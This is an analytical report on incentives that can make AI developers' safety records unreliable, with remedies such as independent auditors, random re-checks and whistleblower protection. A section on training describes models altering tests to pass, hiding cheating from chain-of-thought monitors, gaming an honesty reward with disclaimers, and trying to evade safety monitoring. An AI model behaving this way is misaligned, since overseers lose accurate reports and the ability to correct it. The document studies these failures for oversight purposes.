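Aviation's approach depends most on conditions in its industry. Airlines operate thousands of similar flights under shared procedures, pilots' unions can negotiate protections, and the regulator has promised in its rules to limit how it uses the data. AI developers have few of these advantages. A developer could still use an anonymous internal audit to learn how often staff skip steps, but outsiders who want to know whether a particular model passed its tests before release would need the identifiable record.

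None of these studies involved AI agents, which may produce misleading records for different reasons. The nearest equivalent to the threat of punishment for pilots is a grader that can read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong pressure on that text, which resembles aviation's protection of honest reports. Evidence from pilots can't establish whether such protection works as well for models, so that needs to be tested separately.

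## Incentives at AI developers and how to counter them

Customers, investors and regulators rely on what an AI developer says about safety, so the developer can gain from a flattering record. There is little public evidence that any developer has deliberately falsified its safety records. But companies and outside reviewers have documented several conditions that could make those records less reliable.

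### The company controls its own record

An AI developer usually writes and stores its own log, decides what to search for in it and chooses what to publish. GovAI notes that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also approves deployments, interprets the policy and receives reports of possible breaches. Staff can report to another executive instead, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. But the person who approved a release may still have to judge later whether the policy allowed it. Even if everyone is honest, a record that only the company writes can't show that it is complete.

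Outside reviewers also depend on the company's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that reviewers may avoid findings that could lead to them losing access to future models. This is an inference about motives, but there is some evidence of the dependence itself. The Indian Express reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident wrote in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies".

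METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report shows how hard it is for outsiders to check for such pressure. Anthropic could review the text before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine and three. METR says Anthropic had addressed many of the issues by revising its own report, which is how a review should work, but outsiders would need the drafts to confirm this explanation.

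### What staff may leave unwritten

Staff who expect a court to read their messages may discuss a problem by phone instead. This is an inference about safety records at AI developers, and the nearest documented case is about competition law. In his August 2024 ruling on Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had deleted internal chats after 24 hours by default and encouraged employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Copying lawyers into safety discussions would hide them from some auditors, since METR's team at Anthropic can't read privileged exchanges with lawyers.

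Deadlines can also tempt a team to release a model first and complete the sign-off later, when refusing would mean withdrawing a product that customers already use. This too is an inference, because no public source describes it happening at an AI developer.

Anthropic has documented time pressure in its own training work. It says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Its automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers were wrong, but overwork is a plausible explanation. A log could have shown a prompt decision on every flag even though these decisions were wrong.

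A hurried approval can also make an open question look settled. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, would require each record to state what the decision does not establish. For example, the committee might write in its sign-off that the cybersecurity tests were unfinished. This would take one sentence and give an auditor something to follow up.

### Meeting a target by counting fewer cases

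Suppose a developer promises to screen 99% of its agent runs but screens only 960 of 1,000, and 35 of the 40 unscreened runs belong to outside evaluators. The developer can raise its coverage from 96% to 99.5% (960 of 965) by declaring those 35 runs out of scope, without screening any more runs.

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has done this to meet a target. In the documented cases, the scope was narrow, possibly for ordinary reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that its work on monitoring agents overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the July 2026 incidents occurred. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

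Definitions also limit when outsiders must review Anthropic's risk reports. Under Anthropic's policy, external review is required if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and is significantly redacted. Otherwise, external review requires a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic helps decide whether a model or report meets these conditions.

In July 2026, Anthropic also changed who must receive the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Those reasons are reasonable, but the new rule is easier to meet, so compliance rates from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

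### Changing the written rule

A company can also close a gap between its practice and its rules by changing the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped this wording, turned several of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and added a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

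Anthropic gave these reasons:

- **Competition.** If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.
- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
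- **Politics.** Governments had acted slowly, and the US debate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Feasibility.** Some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND considers its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

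GovAI reports another justification for the new policy. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Records of threshold decisions would then have been least reliable when the risk was greatest. Anthropic promises less under the new policy, but staff may find it easier to record a high risk honestly.

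GovAI's analysts still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also say the company failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, acknowledges that this impression was easy to get, but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The old policy also had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards. GovAI argues that relying on that clause would have rewarded the company for describing its contribution to the risk as small.

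It is unclear whether the February revision changed the rule to match what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher capability levels, and there is no public evidence that it had already broken the pause commitment. An earlier revision is a clearer example. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work. This explanation is believable because the three extra days had allowed better tests, but the revision also allowed the same delay in future.

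The timing of a change to a safety standard can raise similar questions. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the level's security standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats didn't require protection against such insiders. A reader may accept that argument and still want to know whether the company could have met the earlier standard.

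A policy's version history lets an auditor check an action against the rule in force at the time. Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety policy online and promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. As of May 2026, its website offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the 3.0 rewrite, so readers had to compare that version with its predecessor themselves.

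Published versions of a safety policy don't record rejected drafts, staff objections, or whether people had stopped following a rule before the company changed it. A company can partly fix this by reporting how well it complied with the old version when it publishes the new one. Anthropic did this in October 2024, listing four areas in which it had fallen short over the previous year.

Turning a commitment into a goal also changes what an auditor can check. Anthropic doesn't break its policy by missing a goal on its roadmap. But the policy requires the company's risk reports to discuss missed goals, so an auditor can still check whether Anthropic reported the failure.

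### The company that looks can look worse

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, finds nine and publishes them all. Another has 30, finds three and publishes those. Anyone who compares the published totals will conclude that the first developer is three times as dangerous, although the second had three times as many incidents.

Disclosure has led to bad publicity. For example, The Next Web's headline about 133 million contractor chats without biological-weapons filters was based on Anthropic's own risk report. Brundage and colleagues warn that such reactions could lead developers to obscure safety information or reviewers to soften their criticism. Any claim that this has happened at a particular company is an inference.

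Mother Jones reported in September 2026, citing Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most of the results weren't public. The companies provoke such behaviour in internal tests, and none of the incidents was known to have caused tangible harm, so the unpublished results don't prove concealment. Over the same period, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Readers can't tell how representative those six were without knowing how OpenAI selected them.

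Both companies nevertheless disclosed serious failures in 2026, including some that outsiders could not have found, so developers do not always act on the incentive to stay silent.

### Training a model to produce a clean record

Companies can create a similar incentive for the model itself through the grader that scores its attempts in reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding model passes a test 30% of the time when it solves the problem honestly, and every time when it cheats by altering the test. A pass earns one point, but the grader also reads the chain of thought and subtracts a point if it mentions cheating.

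| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheat and write about it | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Cheat without writing about it | 1 |

The developer wants the model to work honestly, but these scores reward cheating that the model doesn't mention in its chain of thought. The chain of thought would then show fewer signs of cheating while the model's behaviour got worse.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which one model monitored another during training. The monitor caught cheating much more reliably when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With enough of this training, the monitored model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often.

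Later experiments have found similar effects in other settings, including some where the grader saw only the final answer. But the effect depends on the task and the amount of pressure. OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning while training GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no measurable effect when it repeated the training to study the accident.

It is hard to tell from the records alone whether a model has become more honest or better at hiding its cheating. Anthropic argued that if Claude Opus 4 had learned to hide its cheating, mentions of cheating in its reasoning should have fallen faster than the cheating itself, but the two fell at the same rate. METR found this unconvincing because it isn't obvious what rates to expect when a model learns to hide cheating, and Anthropic could count only the cheating it had caught.

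Training can distort other text in the record too. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty, and these would have misled an auditor who took them as evidence of candour. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

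If a monitor stops bad runs during training and flagged runs lose their reward, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without behaving any better. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid encouraging this.

Training a model affects records of its actions less when a separate system keeps them, because the training doesn't change how, for example, a network gateway logs connections. But a model can learn to avoid the systems that keep those records. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Another AI model simulated all the tool results, so the experiment is evidence that the model tends to try to evade monitoring, but it doesn't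 show whether the model could do so on real systems.

### Which remedies are in force

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is a voluntary promise with no legal force.

| Remedy | In force | Promised | Only proposed |
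|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors that the company neither chooses nor pays | None known | External audits under the accord and Anthropic's roughly annual compliance review, without a known guarantee of either condition | Payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy |
| Random re-checks | None known as a standing requirement | None known | Surprise repeats of evaluations and checks of sign-offs |
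| Heavier penalty for a missing record | In US civil lawsuits, if a party destroyed electronic evidence on purpose | None known | The same principle in safety audits |
| Protected reporting | Anthropic's internal channel | None known | Limits on punishment for people who report their own mistakes |
| Whistleblower protection | Laws in California and the EU | None known | Wider coverage |
| Log-keeping separate from product teams | Practice varies, with no known general requirement | Anthropic's goal of central logs, without a stated separation | An independent team |
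| Published population counts | Occasional voluntary figures | None known | Regular, audited counts |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Gujarat trial supports having auditors selected and paid independently, although it tested this together with re-checks and bonuses. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026 but didn't recommend one, because evidence about them is scarce.

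In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. So few companies build frontier models that a specialist auditor might struggle to stay below that threshold. Anthropic's policy is looser. Its reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A reviewer that earned half its income from AI developers could comply.

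The main objection to assigning auditors at random is a shortage of expertise. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies. A randomly assigned auditor could be independent and still miss a badly configured monitor. Drawing auditors from a vetted pool would reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountancy after the Enron scandal.

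Other payers would have interests of their own. An insurer has good reason to measure risks accurately, but it may care less about losses above its policy limit. A regulator's fund could come under political pressure.

The auditor's task matters as much as its independence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company whose rules are too weak can still pass an honest compliance review. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

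Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the first. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. An auditor's independence is therefore not enough to rule out a deliberate cover-up.

### Re-checks and penalties for missing records

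Re-checking a random share of sign-offs can deter false entries at a modest cost. If ten sign-offs in a year are false and an auditor investigates 5% of all sign-offs, the auditor has a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. At 20%, the chance is 89%. The auditor must also be able to recognise a false entry, for example by comparing the sign-off with computer records and interviewing the people it names.

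METR interviewed an Anthropic employee who hadn't seen the company's written answers. Anthropic had found candidates partly through an open call for volunteers on Slack, and volunteers may differ from other staff, so drawing names at random would be better. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers internally, which is an easy way to give anyone who knows of a mistake a chance to object.

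The objections to re-checks are mostly practical. Repeating a large evaluation is expensive, and unannounced access conflicts with the security rules that protect model weights. A company could start with documents and small tests, but its staff might then be most careful with the records that are easiest to check.

A penalty for missing records addresses the advantage that a firm gains by losing an incriminating log. Suppose an auditor reads a damaging record with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty *U*. If the company deletes the record, the auditor notices the gap with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *M*. Keeping the record is cheaper for the company only if

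*qM* > *pU*, or *M* > (*p*/*q*)*U*

Better detection can replace a harsher penalty. If the auditor reads half of the records but notices only a quarter of the gaps, the penalty for a gap must be more than twice as heavy. If software compares every entry with a list kept by a second writer and finds every gap, a penalty just over half as heavy is enough.

Severe penalties can also backfire. They punish a firm that loses a log by accident, and they may lead staff to invent an entry rather than leave a field blank. Companies might also resist agreeing to keep records. US courts avoid punishing accidents too harshly by considering intent. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a judge or jury may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. This is fair to careless companies, but intent is difficult to prove. Safety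 auditors could instead impose a moderate penalty for any gap, a heavier one for repeated gaps, and the heaviest for a false entry.

### People who report problems

Protected reporting, as used in aviation, encourages people to admit mistakes by limiting how others can use the reports against them. Anthropic already lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy and promises to protect them from retaliation. It has also introduced a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But the promise to protect staff is Anthropic's commitment about its own conduct, and Anthropic can revise it.

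A low number of reports may mean that there are few problems or that staff don't trust the reporting process. In 2025, Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports of policy breaches related to sabotage risks. METR could interpret the absence of reports more confidently if it knew how many reports staff had made on other subjects.

Protecting reports of mistakes also has drawbacks. If the protection covers deliberate falsification, it shields the people auditors most need to identify. If reports contain no names or dates, outsiders can't connect them to a release. A reasonable compromise would protect prompt reports of honest mistakes and let an auditor see the details in confidence.

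California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, if they reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework, so it may protect an employee who reports that such a statement relies on false logs. EU whistleblower rules cover reports of breaches of the AI Act.

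Contracts can weaken legal protection in practice. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI said it would drop exit terms under which former employees could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

Companies can reasonably object that a whistleblower may misunderstand a technical problem or disclose secrets. Confidential reports to a competent authority reduce both risks. A greater limitation is that whistleblowers can report only what they notice. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for eleven months on its contractor platforms, apparently without anyone at the company realising, so legal protection for whistleblowers would not have revealed the problem sooner.

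### Separate log-keepers and published counts

Someone whose bonus or promotion depends on a launch should not be able to edit the records of its safety tests. This restriction is easier to enforce if a separate team keeps the logs. Anthropic's roadmap includes a related goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic's policy calls this an "eyes on everything" state. Storing records centrally doesn't by itself make the team that manages them independent.

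Separating reviewers from developers can leave the reviewers without knowledge they need, because the people who build a training environment often know best whether a warning about it is justified. After reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings, Anthropic planned to tighten the criteria for dismissal and work more closely with the environments' owners. The owners can explain a warning, while someone else makes the final decision and records both the explanation and the decision. Even with this separation, both teams still answer to the same chief executive. Broad monitoring of employees may also lead them to avoid putting sensitive discussions in writing.

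For each period, a developer could publish the number of runs, the number it screened, the number it excluded and why, and the estimated share of incidents its searches found. These figures would help with narrowed scopes and with the unfair comparison between companies that search for incidents and companies that don't. The first company in the earlier example could show that it had found about 90% of its incidents, and the second would have to explain why it had searched so little.

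The figures may reveal how much computing a company does, which competitors would like to know. The company could reduce this problem by publishing percentages and rounded totals and giving exact numbers to an auditor. It could still choose a definition of a run that suits it. The auditor should therefore compare the total with billing or network records and publish any change in the definition beside the new figures.

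Mandatory incident reporting would also put companies that disclose incidents at less of a disadvantage. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said in an interview quoted in The Indian Express that he could not be sure the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary. State laws already require some reports, but only for the incidents they define. Even under a broad requirement, companies would mostly report the incidents they had found, so a regulator would also need to ask how each company had searched for them.
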